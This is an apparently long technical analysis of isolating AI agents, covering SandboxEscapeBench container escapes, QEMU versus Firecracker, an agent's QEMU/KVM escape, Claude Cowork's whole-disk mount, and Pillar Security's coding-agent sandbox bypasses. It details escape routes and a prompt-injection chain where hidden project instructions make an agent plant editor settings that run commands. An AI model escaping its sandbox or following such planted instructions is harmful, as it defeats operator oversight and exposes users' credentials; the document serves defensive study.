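An escape in a real deployment requires a weakness in the container, hostile code that tries to exploit it, and enough time before somebody notices. In SandboxEscapeBench, Marchand and colleagues planted the weaknesses, told the models to escape, and ran no monitoring that could have interrupted them. A score of 84% is the success rate under those conditions, and the rate per ordinary agent task would be far lower. The researchers warn against reading their results as the likelihood of a break-in at a defended company.

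AISI says that exposed daemons and privileged containers easily arise in developer tools and hastily built prototypes, but neither AISI nor the paper measures how often this happens. The kernel tasks are less typical of current systems; one runs a kernel so old that it still has a flaw fixed in 2016.

A weaker objection is that the models were told to escape. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker supplies that instruction, just as the researchers did. The objection does matter if the worry is that a model will decide to break out by itself, which the benchmark doesn't test. Other tests look at what agents are willing to do. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), *RedCode* tested 19 models on more than 4,000 cases of risky code, and agents refused dangerous operating-system actions more readily than code with subtle faults.

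An attacker who knows the system can also tell the model which weakness to exploit. To test this, the researchers gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint naming the flaw. The hint helped both models a great deal when token budgets were small. With larger budgets, it roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on the hard tasks but barely changed GPT-5's. The scores without hints may understate the danger from someone who has studied a widely used agent product. Better tools might also have raised the scores, since the models had only a simple agent program and no web search.

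Monitoring would probably have stopped some of the attempts, especially those that crashed the sandbox. But it would have had to act quickly, since most successful runs in the first round took fewer than 25 messages. Many attempts cost only about a dollar, so an attacker who isn't cut off can afford to keep trying.

The results are most useful to an operator who already knows that a container has one of these weaknesses. If the weakness is a configuration mistake, the operator should assume that a strong model under hostile control will escape. The newer results support nearly the same assumption for published, unpatched flaws.

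### Four escape routes the researchers had not planned

During development, models found four ways out of the container that the researchers had not intended. Two exploited the virtual machine's setup rather than the container's settings. The software that created the virtual machine had left a publicly known login on it, a default password in one case and a default key in the other. The models used these to log in from the container over the network. The researchers turned off password logins and had each virtual machine generate its own key.

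This mistake would be easy to repeat in a real system. A reviewer could check every container setting, find nothing wrong, and miss an administration service that accepts connections from inside the container. InfoQ (2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company over the open network from a test container, without needing to escape.

The other two routes used kernel flaws. The researchers had chosen old kernels that contained the flaws they wanted to test, but these kernels also had other flaws that were easier to exploit, and the models used those instead. In the level 5 task that it solved twice, Opus 4.5 identified the kernel version, worked out that an older flaw should apply, and used it, although the researchers had left a ready-made exploit for the intended flaw within its reach. To close these routes, the researchers removed a kernel feature in one task and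 withdrew a capability in the other.

An operator should therefore update the whole kernel rather than patch only the publicized flaw. These routes also mean that a model may pass a level 5 task with less skill than the rating suggests, so the researchers read the records of successful escapes to check how each one worked.

The security specialists who built SandboxEscapeBench to test container escapes still left openings they hadn't noticed. Most developers setting up a container for an agent have less experience and less time.

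### Hypervisor isolation, and when a hardened container is enough

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) advises against relying on ordinary containers as a strong security boundary. According to Marchand and colleagues, the agency calls for hypervisor isolation at a minimum, with a container inside the virtual machine to remove unnecessary network access and other privileges. With that setup, Copy Fail would have given an attacker control of the guest kernel, but not of the host or other customers' machines.

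LexisNexis' *LNB News 02/02/2024* (2024) reports that the NCSC's container guidance also covers how to ensure that container images, the packaged files that containers start from, include only trusted software. That rule can cover the image a code interpreter starts from, but not the code the model then writes.

*PCI Kubernetes Section9 Runtime Security* (2022), which advises the payment card industry, similarly recommends considering hypervisor-level isolation or a dedicated sandbox, such as gVisor, for high-risk workloads. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, explains that a kernel usually has a larger attack surface (more code that an attacker can reach) than a hypervisor. It treats the choice between kernel-level and hypervisor-level isolation as a balance between risk and performance, and notes that a system can use both.

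Hansen Partnership's *Measuring the Horizontal Attack Profile of Nabla Containers* objected to this argument on the grounds that people felt hypervisors were safer but hadn't measured the difference. SandboxEscapeBench doesn't settle the matter. It shows that weakened containers fail, but it excludes escapes from virtual machines, so it doesn't show how often they would fail under similar attacks.

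The shared kernel is therefore the main reason to follow the NCSC's advice, and Copy Fail makes it a good reason. Code can also escape from virtual machines. Cybernews' *Critical Linux kernel vulnerability leads to full KVM escape* reports an October 2026 flaw in the host's networking code that let virtual machines reach the host.

Hardened containers remain a reasonable choice for code that the operator trusts. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions permits them if they meet minimum security measures. GOV.UK PaaS, a hosting service for UK public bodies, used containers to separate its users' applications, according to *How GOV.UK PaaS meets the NCSC Cloud Security Principles*. Its users were known organisations running their own software, which is much less risky than running code that a model writes after reading an untrusted web page.

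A hardened container can also be enough for hostile code if an escape would gain the attacker almost nothing. In the benchmark, for example, each container ran in a virtual machine made for the test. A company could likewise give each customer a virtual machine and run that customer's agents in containers inside it. An escape would then expose only that customer's other work, as long as the machine holds no credentials for the rest of the company's systems. Different customers still need a virtual machine or gVisor between them.

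## Large and minimal virtual machine monitors: QEMU and Firecracker

An operator who moves hostile code from a container to a virtual machine still has to choose a virtual machine monitor (VMM). QEMU and Firecracker both run on KVM, but they differ in how much hardware they emulate, how much memory they use and how quickly they start a virtual machine.

### Why QEMU imitates so much hardware

When an operating system starts, it looks for a disk, a clock, a keyboard, a display and other devices, and it can use only those it has drivers for. Many of those drivers are for physical devices, some decades old. A general-purpose VMM is meant to run unmodified systems such as Windows, so it has to imitate those devices. It also supplies a BIOS, the program a PC runs first to load its operating system, and a PCI bus, through which the parts of a PC find each other. Data centre operators want further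 features, such as the ability to move a running virtual machine to another host.

QEMU offers all of this. In the 2020 Firecracker paper, Agache, Brooker and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) counted more than 40 emulated devices and over 1.4 million lines of code in QEMU at the time. They also cited research that found QEMU needed up to 270 different system calls, more than any other package in the Ubuntu Linux version studied.

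A guest controls a device by writing commands and memory addresses to it, and the VMM has to interpret whatever the guest writes. If QEMU fails to check one of those values, hostile code in the guest may be able to overwrite QEMU's memory and then do anything on the host that QEMU is allowed to do. Even a sound card that no agent uses is open to this attack while it is attached.

### What Firecracker leaves out

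AWS built Firecracker for Lambda, a service that runs customers' short programs, called functions, on demand. Lambda originally gave each customer separate virtual machines and used containers to isolate that customer's functions from one another. AWS disliked this design because containers required a trade-off between security and compatibility, and packing functions into fixed-size virtual machines wasted capacity. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), customers also wanted faster scaling, which AWS couldn't build on traditional virtual machines.

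To replace QEMU, Firecracker's engineers started from crosvm, Google's VMM for Chrome OS, and mostly removed code, including the USB and graphics drivers. The result emulated only a network card, a disk, serial ports and part of a keyboard controller. The keyboard controller took fewer than 50 lines of code and the disk about 1,400. Firecracker had no BIOS or PCI bus, couldn't move a running virtual machine to another host, and couldn't start Windows without significant changes.

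AWS left shared folders out of Firecracker for security reasons. File system code is large and complicated, and a guest that can only read and write blocks on a virtual disk can reach much less of the host kernel.

Firecracker also includes a "jailer", which confines the Firecracker process before the guest starts. It gives the process its own small file tree, removes its privileges and allows only 24 kinds of system call, with checks on their arguments. An attacker who takes over Firecracker is then still inside a second sandbox. The jailer is optional, and Ghosh acknowledges that the first version of Tracekit Box runs Firecracker without it.

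These were the differences in 2020, when AWS compared Firecracker 0.20 with QEMU 4.2:

| | QEMU | Firecracker |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | over 1.4 million | about 50,000 |
| Imitated devices | more than 40 | network, disk, serial ports, part of a keyboard controller |
| Kinds of system call | up to 270 | 24 with the jailer |
| Extra memory per machine | about 131 MB | about 3 MB |
| Network speed, receiving one stream | 23.8 Gb/s | 15.6 Gb/s |

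Line counts exaggerate how much more code an attacker can target in QEMU than in Firecracker, because much of QEMU's code supports devices and processors that any one machine doesn't use. They also leave out KVM, which both VMMs use and which had another 120,000 lines in 2020. Including KVM, switching from QEMU to Firecracker cut the total from about 1.5 million lines to 170,000 and raised KVM's share of it from about 8% to 70%.

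Firecracker has grown since then. According to its release notes, version 1.13.0 added optional PCI support, and version 1.16.0 added a preview of attaching disks and network cards to a running virtual machine. The new code has needed repairs. In version 1.14.4, the developers gave the PCI option checks that the older way of connecting devices already had. They also fixed a fault that let a guest make Firecracker use too much of the host's memory. An operator who doesn't need PCI can leave it off.

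### Memory and start time

Memory overhead was decisive for Lambda. A server with 1 TB of memory could hold 8,000 functions of 128 MB each. At 131 MB per machine, QEMU's overhead for 8,000 machines would have taken up another terabyte, compared with 24 GB for Firecracker. The overhead matters much less for a coding agent with 4 GB of memory, where QEMU adds only about 3%.

Firecracker's advantage in start time was smaller than its reputation suggests. AWS compared it with a version of QEMU built with few options, using the same stripped-down Linux kernel for both. Firecracker started the guest's first program about 50 milliseconds sooner than QEMU. If AWS had already configured the machine, Firecracker took half as long as QEMU. Using Ubuntu's standard kernel added 900 milliseconds, partly because that kernel waited for old devices that Firecracker doesn't have.

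Slow starts therefore come mostly from the firmware and operating system usually run on QEMU. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured a start time of about 6.5 seconds for an ordinary virtual machine with QEMU, standard firmware and Linux. A container in the same test took roughly 0.03 seconds, judging by the paper's ratios.

The published figures for Firecracker have barely changed. The vendor comparison *firecracker vs cloud hypervisor*, from Northflank, still gives a start time of 125 milliseconds and less than 5 MiB of memory overhead. It lists a start time of under 100 milliseconds for Cloud Hypervisor, another small VMM. Cloud Hypervisor shares much of its code with Firecracker and can also run Windows.

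Overhead figures leave out the memory that the guest uses. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which DeepSeek trains and tests its agents. One of its servers has run 3,200 containers or 800 Firecracker microVMs without trouble. MicroVMs waste memory because the host and each guest keep separate copies of the same files, and because a guest doesn't automatically return memory it no longer needs. In a test, letting the guests share one copy of their common files cut peak memory use by 40.2%.

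AWS advises public cloud providers not to share files between virtual machines, because one customer can sometimes work out what another is doing from how quickly shared data loads. DeepSeek can accept that risk more easily because all the sandboxes are its own.

### How slow starts encourage reuse

Suppose a code interpreter runs a 3-second task. If the virtual machine takes 10 seconds to start, startup accounts for 77% of the 13-second total. If it takes 0.15 seconds, startup accounts for 5% of the total.

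The operator with the slow machine can save time by keeping it for the next task. Over 100 tasks, one start and 300 seconds of work take 310 seconds, or 3.1 seconds per task instead of 13. The operator with the fast machine would save less than 0.15 seconds per task. A slow start can therefore lead an operator to create a persistent workspace without planning to.

Sandboxes are sometimes reused even when new ones start quickly. Lambda reuses each microVM for up to 12 hours, but only to run one function for one customer. DeepSeek's service for very short tasks runs them in containers prepared in advance, then does what Huang and colleagues call a "best-effort cleanup".

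An operator can also start machines in advance and use each one only once, so the user doesn't wait and no task inherits anything from another. The average number of machines being prepared is the rate at which tasks arrive multiplied by the start time. To supply 8 new machines a second, AWS needs one spare if each takes 125 milliseconds to start, but would need 80 if each took 10 seconds. The operator still pays for the time each machine spends starting.

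Start time matters little for longer jobs. The median microVM in DeepSeek's system lived for 15.5 minutes, so a 10-second start would add about 1% to its running time. An operator whose agents work for that long can't justify reusing machines to save start time, and has little reason to choose Firecracker for its speed.

### When a sandbox is ready to use

The figure of 0.15 seconds is for a bare microVM. AWS measured the time until the guest's kernel started its first program, on a machine with no network connection. Adding a network connection took Firecracker another 20 milliseconds. An agent also needs its files, its software packages and a program that receives its commands.

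Papers measure startup time to different endpoints. *Nanvix* (2026) includes the network devices and the application in its measurement, and notes that an earlier paper on a rival system reported only the boot time, not the time until that system could answer a web request. *pokiSEC* (2025), which covers a Windows sandbox for studying malware on QEMU, reports the time to the login screen separately from the time to a usable desktop.

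Ghosh's full test of Tracekit Box on Firecracker 1.17.0 takes 28.5 seconds, nearly 200 times the 0.15 seconds a bare machine takes to start. The test includes downloading a system image, starting the machine and running 13 security checks, so 28.5 seconds is only an upper limit on the start time.

How an image is loaded can affect start time far more than the choice of VMM. In a DeepSeek test, starting 8,192 containers on ten machines took more than an hour when each container had to download and unpack its whole image first, and about 35 minutes when containers fetched only the parts they used. An operator with slow starts should measure each startup step before replacing the VMM or reusing machines.

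### GPT 5.6-Cyber against a QEMU machine

The security argument for a small VMM got a practical test in August 2026. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how a company researcher asked GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model the company could access in preview, to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine and read a file on the host.

The host was the researcher's own development computer, which ran Debian 12, an older version of that Linux distribution. The agent ran on the host and logged in to the virtual machine, where it could do anything. The researcher expected that failed exploit attempts would crash the virtual machine and didn't want the agent to crash too. This arrangement made cheating possible, but the researcher could check the final exploit for it.

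| Set-up | Components attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Host as found | KVM | Host locked up after about an hour, no escape |
| Host with Debian's latest kernel | libslirp | Escape |
| QEMU and libslirp rebuilt from the latest source code | QEMU, KVM and libslirp | Escape |
| Firecracker | Linux kernel | Host locked up, no escape |

Trail of Bits counts the first result as one of three escapes, although the exploit crashed the host before the agent could read the file. The agent had found that the host was vulnerable to Januscape, a KVM flaw disclosed a few weeks earlier, and had written its own exploit. The researcher had "no doubt" that a revised version would have worked. That may be right, but code that crashes a host through Januscape was already public, so the crash alone doesn't show that the agent had got much further than that code. SandboxEscapeBench counted a crash as a failure.

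The other two escapes were real. In the second stage, the agent got out through libslirp, a library that gives virtual machines network access and that the researcher had never heard of. Debian 12 still supplied an old version with a published flaw. The agent combined this flaw with another bug that the library's developers had fixed without marking it as a security problem.

For the third stage, the researcher built the newest QEMU and libslirp from source and left out features the machine didn't need. The agent worked for about 12 hours, gave up on several approaches, and then combined four flaws: one in QEMU, one in libslirp, and two in KVM. Three were unknown when the agent found them. The fourth already had a fix, but the fix hadn't reached Debian's kernel.

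Some defences worked. The agent also found a serious fault in QEMU's display code but couldn't exploit it because the machine ran without a display. AppArmor, a Linux feature that limits which files a program can open, stopped an attack through the host's print server.

### How much the test proves

The title of Trail of Bits' article is broader than its evidence. One researcher tested one computer, and the old distribution helped the agent in every successful attack. In the second stage, the distribution supplied the flawed library, and in the third, it lacked the fix for one of the four flaws. With an up-to-date distribution, the agent would have had to find a substitute for that flaw. But the other three had no fix at the time, so installing updates promptly wouldn't have removed them.

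The researcher had also switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, which AWS treats as essential in a public cloud. The agent tried to exploit these flaws but found the results too unreliable, so the missing protections probably didn't determine the outcome.

Running the agent on the host is harder to discount. The agent could keep its notes and carry on after each crash, while the researcher restarted the computer. It may also have learned the host's software versions and settings more easily than code inside the virtual machine could. A real attacker could run a model on a server elsewhere and keep the model's notes in the same way, but someone would probably investigate if a company's server kept crashing.

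The comparison with Firecracker is the weakest part of the test. Trail of Bits doesn't say how long the agent spent on Firecracker and concedes that more time might have led to an escape. It also counted a locked-up host in the agent's favor against QEMU but as a failure against Firecracker. Still, the agent reported three flaws in QEMU and two in libslirp from the third stage alone, while Trail of Bits mentions none in Firecracker's own code. One would expect fewer flaws in a much smaller program, but confirming this would take equal effort on both.

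A lock-up is also serious for a company that runs many customers' agents on one server, because one hostile agent can stop all the others. The latest Linux source code already had fixes for every kernel flaw the agent used to lock up the Firecracker host.

### Januscape, a flaw beneath both VMMs

Prasakis argues that a microVM keeps the host's kernel out of reach, so that an attacker has to escape through the VMM. On Linux this is too strong, because every guest relies on KVM in that kernel. Januscape is a flaw in KVM itself, and replacing QEMU with Firecracker leaves it in place. (Prasakis's own sandbox runs on macOS, which doesn't use KVM.)

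The flaw is in code that translates the guest's memory addresses into the host's. Modern processors do most of this translation in hardware, but KVM still contains an older software method called shadow paging. Under certain conditions, the shadow paging code kept using memory after KVM had released it for other purposes, which corrupted the host kernel's data. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359* lists a crash, code execution on the host and a full escape from the guest as possible results.

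The security researcher Hyunwoo Kim found the bug after about 16 years. A security specialist quoted in SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* says it lasted so long because most servers never run the old code, so few people had reviewed it. Nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run other virtual machines inside it, brings that code back into use.

Хакер's *Linux-уязвимость Januscape позволяет атаковать хост из гостевой VM* (2026) explains that exploiting the flaw requires nested virtualization and administrator rights in the guest, but does not depend on QEMU or any other VMM. Many agent sandboxes already give the code they run administrator rights. Kim published code that crashes the host and withheld a second exploit that he says takes it over. Google paid him $250,000 through a reward programme for KVM flaws.

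The fix added a single line, which the Linux developers accepted on 19 June 2026. Debian released it for newer versions on 5 July but had not yet done so for Debian 12. On 11 July, *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available* (Arnold, 2026) still listed the fix as pending for every Ubuntu release. Arnold advised operators to turn off nested virtualization in the meantime, after checking whether anyone depended on it.

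That setting would have protected Trail of Bits' host in the first stage. It might also have helped in the third, because both KVM flaws in the final attack appear, from their short descriptions, to be in the same shadow-paging code. Most agents don't need to start their own virtual machines, so operators lose little by leaving nested virtualization off permanently.

A product built on a small VMM can still have weak isolation. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026) examined arrakis, an agent sandbox built on Cloud Hypervisor, and found that code in the guest could create virtual machines. Arrakis had also stayed on one version of Cloud Hypervisor for more than 471 days while 12 newer ones came out, so it missed the fix for a memory flaw that could allow an escape. The researchers praise Cloud Hypervisor for its small attack surface and its testing, and attribute the problems to the way arrakis uses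 it.

### Reasons to keep a larger VMM

*Tide* (2026) calls microVMs the sandbox of choice on hosted agent platforms such as Amazon's AgentCore and E2B. But some agents need hardware or software that Firecracker doesn't support.

DeepSeek uses QEMU to run Android, and full virtual machines for other work that requires a complete operating system, a graphical desktop or 3D graphics. These machines use more memory and processor time than its other sandboxes, but Huang and colleagues consider them necessary for such tasks. Most of DeepSeek's sandboxes are still containers or Firecracker microVMs. An agent that has to test a Windows program also needs a fuller virtual machine.

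Graphics cards are another reason. Unikraft's *Release 12 “Thebe” is here* describes how the company, known for microVMs, added graphics card support in 2026. A customer who wants a card has to request a "full" instance instead of the default "micro" one. The host assigns the whole card to that virtual machine and reserves it until the customer deletes the machine.

Some operators want to share folders between the host and the guest. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) tested three VMMs with Kata Containers, software that runs each container in a small virtual machine, and found that QEMU and Cloud Hypervisor supported shared folders in that setup but Firecracker didn't. DeepSeek faced the same limit and had to design separate storage for its microVMs. Leaving out shared folders protects the host kernel but makes more work for developers. Shared folders also carry their own risks.

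QEMU can also be good enough. DeepSeek runs its ordinary containers inside QEMU virtual machines as a second barrier. One of its agents searched every file on the system, including special files that the kernel provides, and triggered a bug that crashed the kernel. Another ran attack commands in its own container instead of on the practice target and crashed that kernel too. Both crashes were accidental, and a virtual machine of any size should keep such accidents from affecting the physical server. The case for Firecracker is strongest when the code may be deliberately trying to escape.

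### Reducing a larger VMM

An operator who needs QEMU can still remove much of what an attacker could reach, starting with every device that the task doesn't use. The unused display in Trail of Bits' test shows that this helps, but it isn't enough on its own, since an escape from the same trimmed machine still succeeded.

QEMU has its own minimal machine type, microvm, which has no PCI bus by default. It can be awkward to use with existing tools. In *MicroVM support*, a thread on the forum for the virtual machine manager Proxmox, a user reports that Proxmox automatically adds PCI components and that QEMU then fails to start.

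Both successful escapes involved the networking library libslirp. QEMU can run without it by connecting guests through virtual network interfaces in the host kernel, as Firecracker does. The operator then needs more rights and must take more care to set up the network.

The operator should also confine the QEMU process, as the jailer does for Firecracker. QEMU may need many more system calls, so the restrictions will be looser. They can still stop an attacker who takes over QEMU from reaching other customers' files. They help less against a flaw in KVM, which may give the attacker direct access to the host kernel.

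Updates have to cover the host's kernel, the VMM and the libraries it uses. AWS replaces the whole system image on a Lambda server instead of updating packages one by one, because its engineers found it extremely difficult to keep a large fleet consistent any other way. They then check that each fix has reached every machine. A smaller operator can't easily copy that system but can choose a distribution that passes on fixes quickly, which Trail of Bits now considers a requirement.

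Only tasks that need a larger VMM should run on one, preferably on separate servers from the microVMs. Unikraft advertises that its graphics machines can run on the same server as its microVMs. That makes good use of expensive hardware, but code that escapes from a graphics machine through its larger VMM reaches the host where everyone else's microVMs run.

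## Workspaces shared with the user's computer: Claude Cowork and four coding agents

Firecracker leaves out shared folders to protect the host kernel, but an agent that works on a user's own files needs access to them. Sandboxes commonly provide it by sharing a folder from the user's computer. In July 2026, the company Accomplish AI reported that the virtual machine behind Claude Cowork contained the user's whole disk. The same week, Pillar Security reported seven ways to bypass the sandboxes of four coding agents, most of which relied on files the agents had permission to write.

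### The whole disk inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine

Claude Cowork is Anthropic's agent for general office work. A user picks a folder and asks for something, such as a summary of the contracts in it. In a local session on a Mac, the code the model writes runs in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that developers can often judge whether a shell command is safe, but most office workers can't. Cowork therefore needed a boundary that didn't depend on the user's approval.

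According to that account, the virtual machine contained the folder the user had selected and a settings folder, and "nothing else on the host is visible". Anthropic also listed six isolation mechanisms, two of which it enforced outside the guest kernel so that they would keep working if the agent gained administrator rights in the guest.

The Hacker News reports that Accomplish AI found Cowork mounted the Mac's entire disk in the virtual machine with write permission. This made the disk's files part of the virtual machine's own file tree. Each session ran under a new user account that had no special rights and couldn't see the mount. A background service with administrator rights gave each session the folders that the Mac's user had connected. Anthropic's description was therefore accurate for the session's account, but not for an administrator of the virtual machine.

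Only the guest kernel's permission checks separated the session from the rest of the disk, and an administrator passes those checks. Any route to administrator access, whether a kernel flaw, a mistake in a service that runs as administrator or a leaked password, would have led to the same mount.

Accomplish AI exploited a recently disclosed flaw in the guest's Linux kernel. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* reports a severity score of nearly eight out of ten for the flaw. The agent then read and wrote files across the Mac without triggering a permission prompt. The Cowork app ran under the logged-in user's account, so the agent had that user's rights and could reach cloud credentials and SSH keys, which give access to other machines.

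Cowork's agent didn't have to break through the VMM to reach the Mac's files, because the designers had configured the share to provide them. The files therefore had roughly the protection of a container, where one kernel flaw can be enough to escape.

Oren Yomtov, who led the research, argues that faster patching can't solve this because similar flaws keep appearing in Linux, and each one makes the attack work again. Copy Fail, which went unnoticed for nearly nine years, supports his argument. Updates still limit how long attackers can use a published flaw, but sharing fewer files with the sandbox would have protected the Mac against flaws nobody had found yet.

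The researchers started the attack themselves by sending the agent one short message. Neither news report describes a test in which a hostile document triggered the attack. The demonstration shows what a compromised agent could reach, but not how easily a stranger could have compromised it.

Anthropic concluded from its earlier incidents that established components such as hypervisors had held up while the parts its own engineers built around them had failed, and this incident fits that pattern. Mounting the whole disk once may have made it easier to connect new folders while the machine was running, but neither report gives Anthropic's reason for the design.

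### Anthropic's response and the move to the cloud

Accomplish AI estimates that the flaw, which it named SharedRoot, exposed the files of about 500,000 people who ran local Cowork sessions on Macs. Neither The Hacker News nor The Next Web explains how the company arrived at that number or mentions an attack on a real user.

Anthropic closed the report as "informative" and didn't issue a fix. The Hacker News also calls the flaw "patched", but this only means that the latest version ran sessions in the cloud by default. People who chose local sessions remained exposed. It's unclear from the articles why Anthropic considered a fix unnecessary, or whether the report was related to the move to the cloud.

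SC Media's *Researchers detail attack chain escaping Anthropic’s Claude Cowork sandbox* (2026) describes a Windows finding from the same month. Researchers at Armadin gained administrator rights in Cowork's virtual machine and removed its network restrictions. The "escape" in the headline was from an inner sandbox to the rest of the virtual machine. This time Anthropic gave its reasoning. It doesn't consider the finding a security issue because the attacker must already be able to run code on the host.

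That answer is reasonable for the host's files, since such an attacker could usually read them without Cowork. But it doesn't address the risk that an intruder could hide by working inside a virtual machine that the company's security software can't inspect. It also doesn't apply to SharedRoot, which began with code running inside the virtual machine that was supposed to contain it.

Local sessions are becoming rarer. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview*, the company gives each cloud session a temporary sandbox on its servers and destroys the sandbox when the session ends. Local execution remains available for existing desktop installations, but on the Pro and Max plans it covers only tasks, including scheduled ones, that users started on the device before 6 October 2026. Organisations can still turn off cloud sessions and leave local ones available.

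### Pillar Security's seven findings

Sharing only the connected folder would have closed the route that Accomplish AI found. It would have done little to stop most of the attacks that Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) describe in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, because those attacks used files inside the project folder. The three work for Pillar Security, which tested OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity, and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent.

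| Product | What got past the sandbox | Status according to Pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | macOS features that the sandbox policy didn't block | Google accepted it as valid but lowered its rating |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Access to Docker's background service | Fixed, with one advisory |
| Cursor | An altered program in the project's Python environment | Fixed |
| Cursor | Git settings outside the protected location | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
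| Codex | A Git command approved by name | Fixed in version 0.95.0; OpenAI paid a high-severity bounty |
| Cursor | Commands in the project's hook settings | Fixed in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | Commands in the project's task settings | Google accepted it as valid but lowered its rating |

Cohen and colleagues sort these into four classes of failure. The first is a policy that allows everything it doesn't explicitly block. Antigravity's macOS policy worked this way, so one overlooked operating system feature was enough to get around it. A policy that denies everything by default avoids this, but its developers have to find and permit every feature that legitimate work requires.

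Lists of "safe" commands fail when they match only the command's name. Codex ran one Git command without asking because it normally only displays information, but the command's options and Git's settings could make it do more. IBM's testers had found the same weakness in the GitHub assistant's allowlist.

Background services are a third class. An agent that is allowed to send requests to Docker's service can use that service's rights on the host, even if the sandbox correctly blocks the agent from taking the same actions directly. Code in a container with the same access can do this too. Developers' computers often run other services of this kind, including databases and build tools.

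The remaining four findings concern project settings files that work as programs. Software projects commonly use such files to set how an editor builds the project, which checks it runs before saving a change, or which copy of Python it uses. A sandbox that treats these files as plain text doesn't account for what other programs will do with them.

### A permitted file that acts later

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a project from the internet, and a document in the project contains hidden instructions.

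1. The agent reads the document, follows the instructions and writes a settings file in the project folder. The sandbox allows this because the agent may write anywhere in the project.
2. The agent fixes the bug and reports that it has finished. Its processes stop, and none of them has broken a rule.
3. The user's editor, which runs outside the sandbox, reads the settings file and runs the command in it.
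4. That command has all the user's rights, so it can open passwords and private files that the agent couldn't reach.

One Antigravity finding followed this pattern with a file of editor tasks. In one Cursor finding, the agent altered a program in the project's Python environment, and an editor extension ran it while looking for available versions of Python. Cohen and colleagues note that a program on the host can pick up a file microseconds after the agent writes it, so the user may have no time to step in.

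The sandbox fails here because it confines a process, but the file the process writes stays on the disk after the process ends. Nothing records that a confined program wrote the file, and the editor treats it like a file the user wrote. Security engineers call a program like the editor a confused deputy, because someone else gets it to use its legitimate authority on their behalf.

A more disposable sandbox doesn't solve the problem, because the shared folder persists after the sandbox is gone. An operator could create a new microVM for every task and destroy it seconds after the task ended, and the planted file would still be in the folder.

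The next reader of a shared file may also be another agent. Anthropic warns that an agent reloads some files every time it starts, such as its notes from earlier sessions, so an instruction planted in one of them can take effect each time. Hosted sandboxes that keep their state between tasks have a similar problem, even though they don't involve the user's computer.

Asking the user whether to trust a project gives only partial protection. Claude Code used to read a project's settings before asking, so a hostile project could run commands before the user answered. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and now has Claude Code wait for the answer. But the user can only judge the project as it is at that moment, and the agent can later add a harmful settings file to the approved folder.

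Cohen and colleagues conclude that agents need a threat model of their own. Anthropic argues instead that agents still read files and start processes like other software, so mature tools can contain them. The mechanism in Pillar's findings is old, since editors ran commands from project files long before agents existed. But a malicious file used to come with the download, where a careful developer could look for it, and now an agent can create one halfway through a job.

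### Disagreement over severity

Google classified both Antigravity findings as "other valid security vulnerabilities" and lowered their ratings because it considered them difficult to exploit. For the macOS finding, it said an attacker would have to deceive the user, or the user would have to trust a project containing hidden instructions. Pillar lists no fix for either. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* summarizes the response as "Google shrugged", which is a little unfair, because Google accepted both reports as valid and praised their quality.

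As Google points out, an attack succeeds only if the user opens the project and the hidden instructions work on a model trained to resist them. But developers routinely open other people's projects, and one hostile project can reach many developers. OpenAI rated its Codex flaw as high severity even though an attacker there also had to get the agent to issue an unwanted command. The flaws differ, so their ratings aren't directly comparable, but a low chance that an attack will succeed is a weak reason to leave open a route to the user's whole account.

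Pillar benefits if its findings look serious, because it sells software that watches for programs acting on files an agent wrote. The fixes and OpenAI's bounty are better evidence of how serious the findings are than Pillar's own description. Pillar marks the Docker finding as fixed and cites one advisory, but the finding affected products from three companies, so the entry doesn't show that Codex or Gemini CLI has changed.

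### Sharing less of the disk

How much a fix inconveniences users matters, because they can run an agent without a sandbox. In Prasakis's informal survey of 68 coding-agent users, fewer than 40% ran their agents in a sandbox, and file sharing was among the main obstacles. He recruited respondents largely through his own network and university, so the figure is only a rough indication.

Accomplish AI recommends sharing only the folders that the user has connected, so that administrator rights in the guest would give the agent no further access to the host. To make those rights harder to gain, the company also advises turning off kernel features that sessions don't need and preventing the sharing service from running programs that a session could have altered. As a fallback, it suggests mounting the whole disk read-only, which would protect the user's files from changes but still let the agent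 read every password and key stored in them.

Cowork lets users connect a folder as read-only, as writable, or as writable without permission to delete. The agent can't change or plant files in a read-only folder, so the user has to provide another folder for the results. This works well for an agent that summarises contracts, but a coding agent needs write access to edit the project.

Employers can further limit the choice in the version of Claude Desktop that runs on third-party platforms, where administrators can list the folders that employees may attach. Anthropic advises against listing a user's home folder, which holds SSH keys and the files that run whenever the user opens a terminal. The software checks where each path leads, so a link inside a permitted folder can't give access to a forbidden one.

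Such a list controls only what people attach, so it wouldn't have stopped SharedRoot, in which Cowork mounted the disk regardless of the user's choice. Anthropic also warns that on Windows the list doesn't confine shell commands in the product's separate coding sessions. Tighter sharing causes small inconveniences. On Windows, for example, Cowork's sandbox doesn't mount USB sticks, so a user has to copy files off the stick before the agent can run a script on them.

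The agent can still access any files the user shares, so Prasakis's sandbox, SideKernel, is also designed to stop mounted files from being sent over the network. Anthropic describes a case in which Claude followed hidden instructions in one workspace file and uploaded other files from the same workspace to an attacker's account, without accessing any files outside that workspace.

### Protecting files that other programs run

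To deal with planted settings, Cohen and colleagues recommend asking the user before an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program on the host. This interrupts legitimate work, because an agent that sets up a project's tests has to edit those files.

The prompts also work less well when there are too many. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the number grew. The company's operating-system sandbox later reduced the number of prompts by 84%. An operator who removes most routine prompts this way can more reasonably expect users to read a rare one about a settings file.

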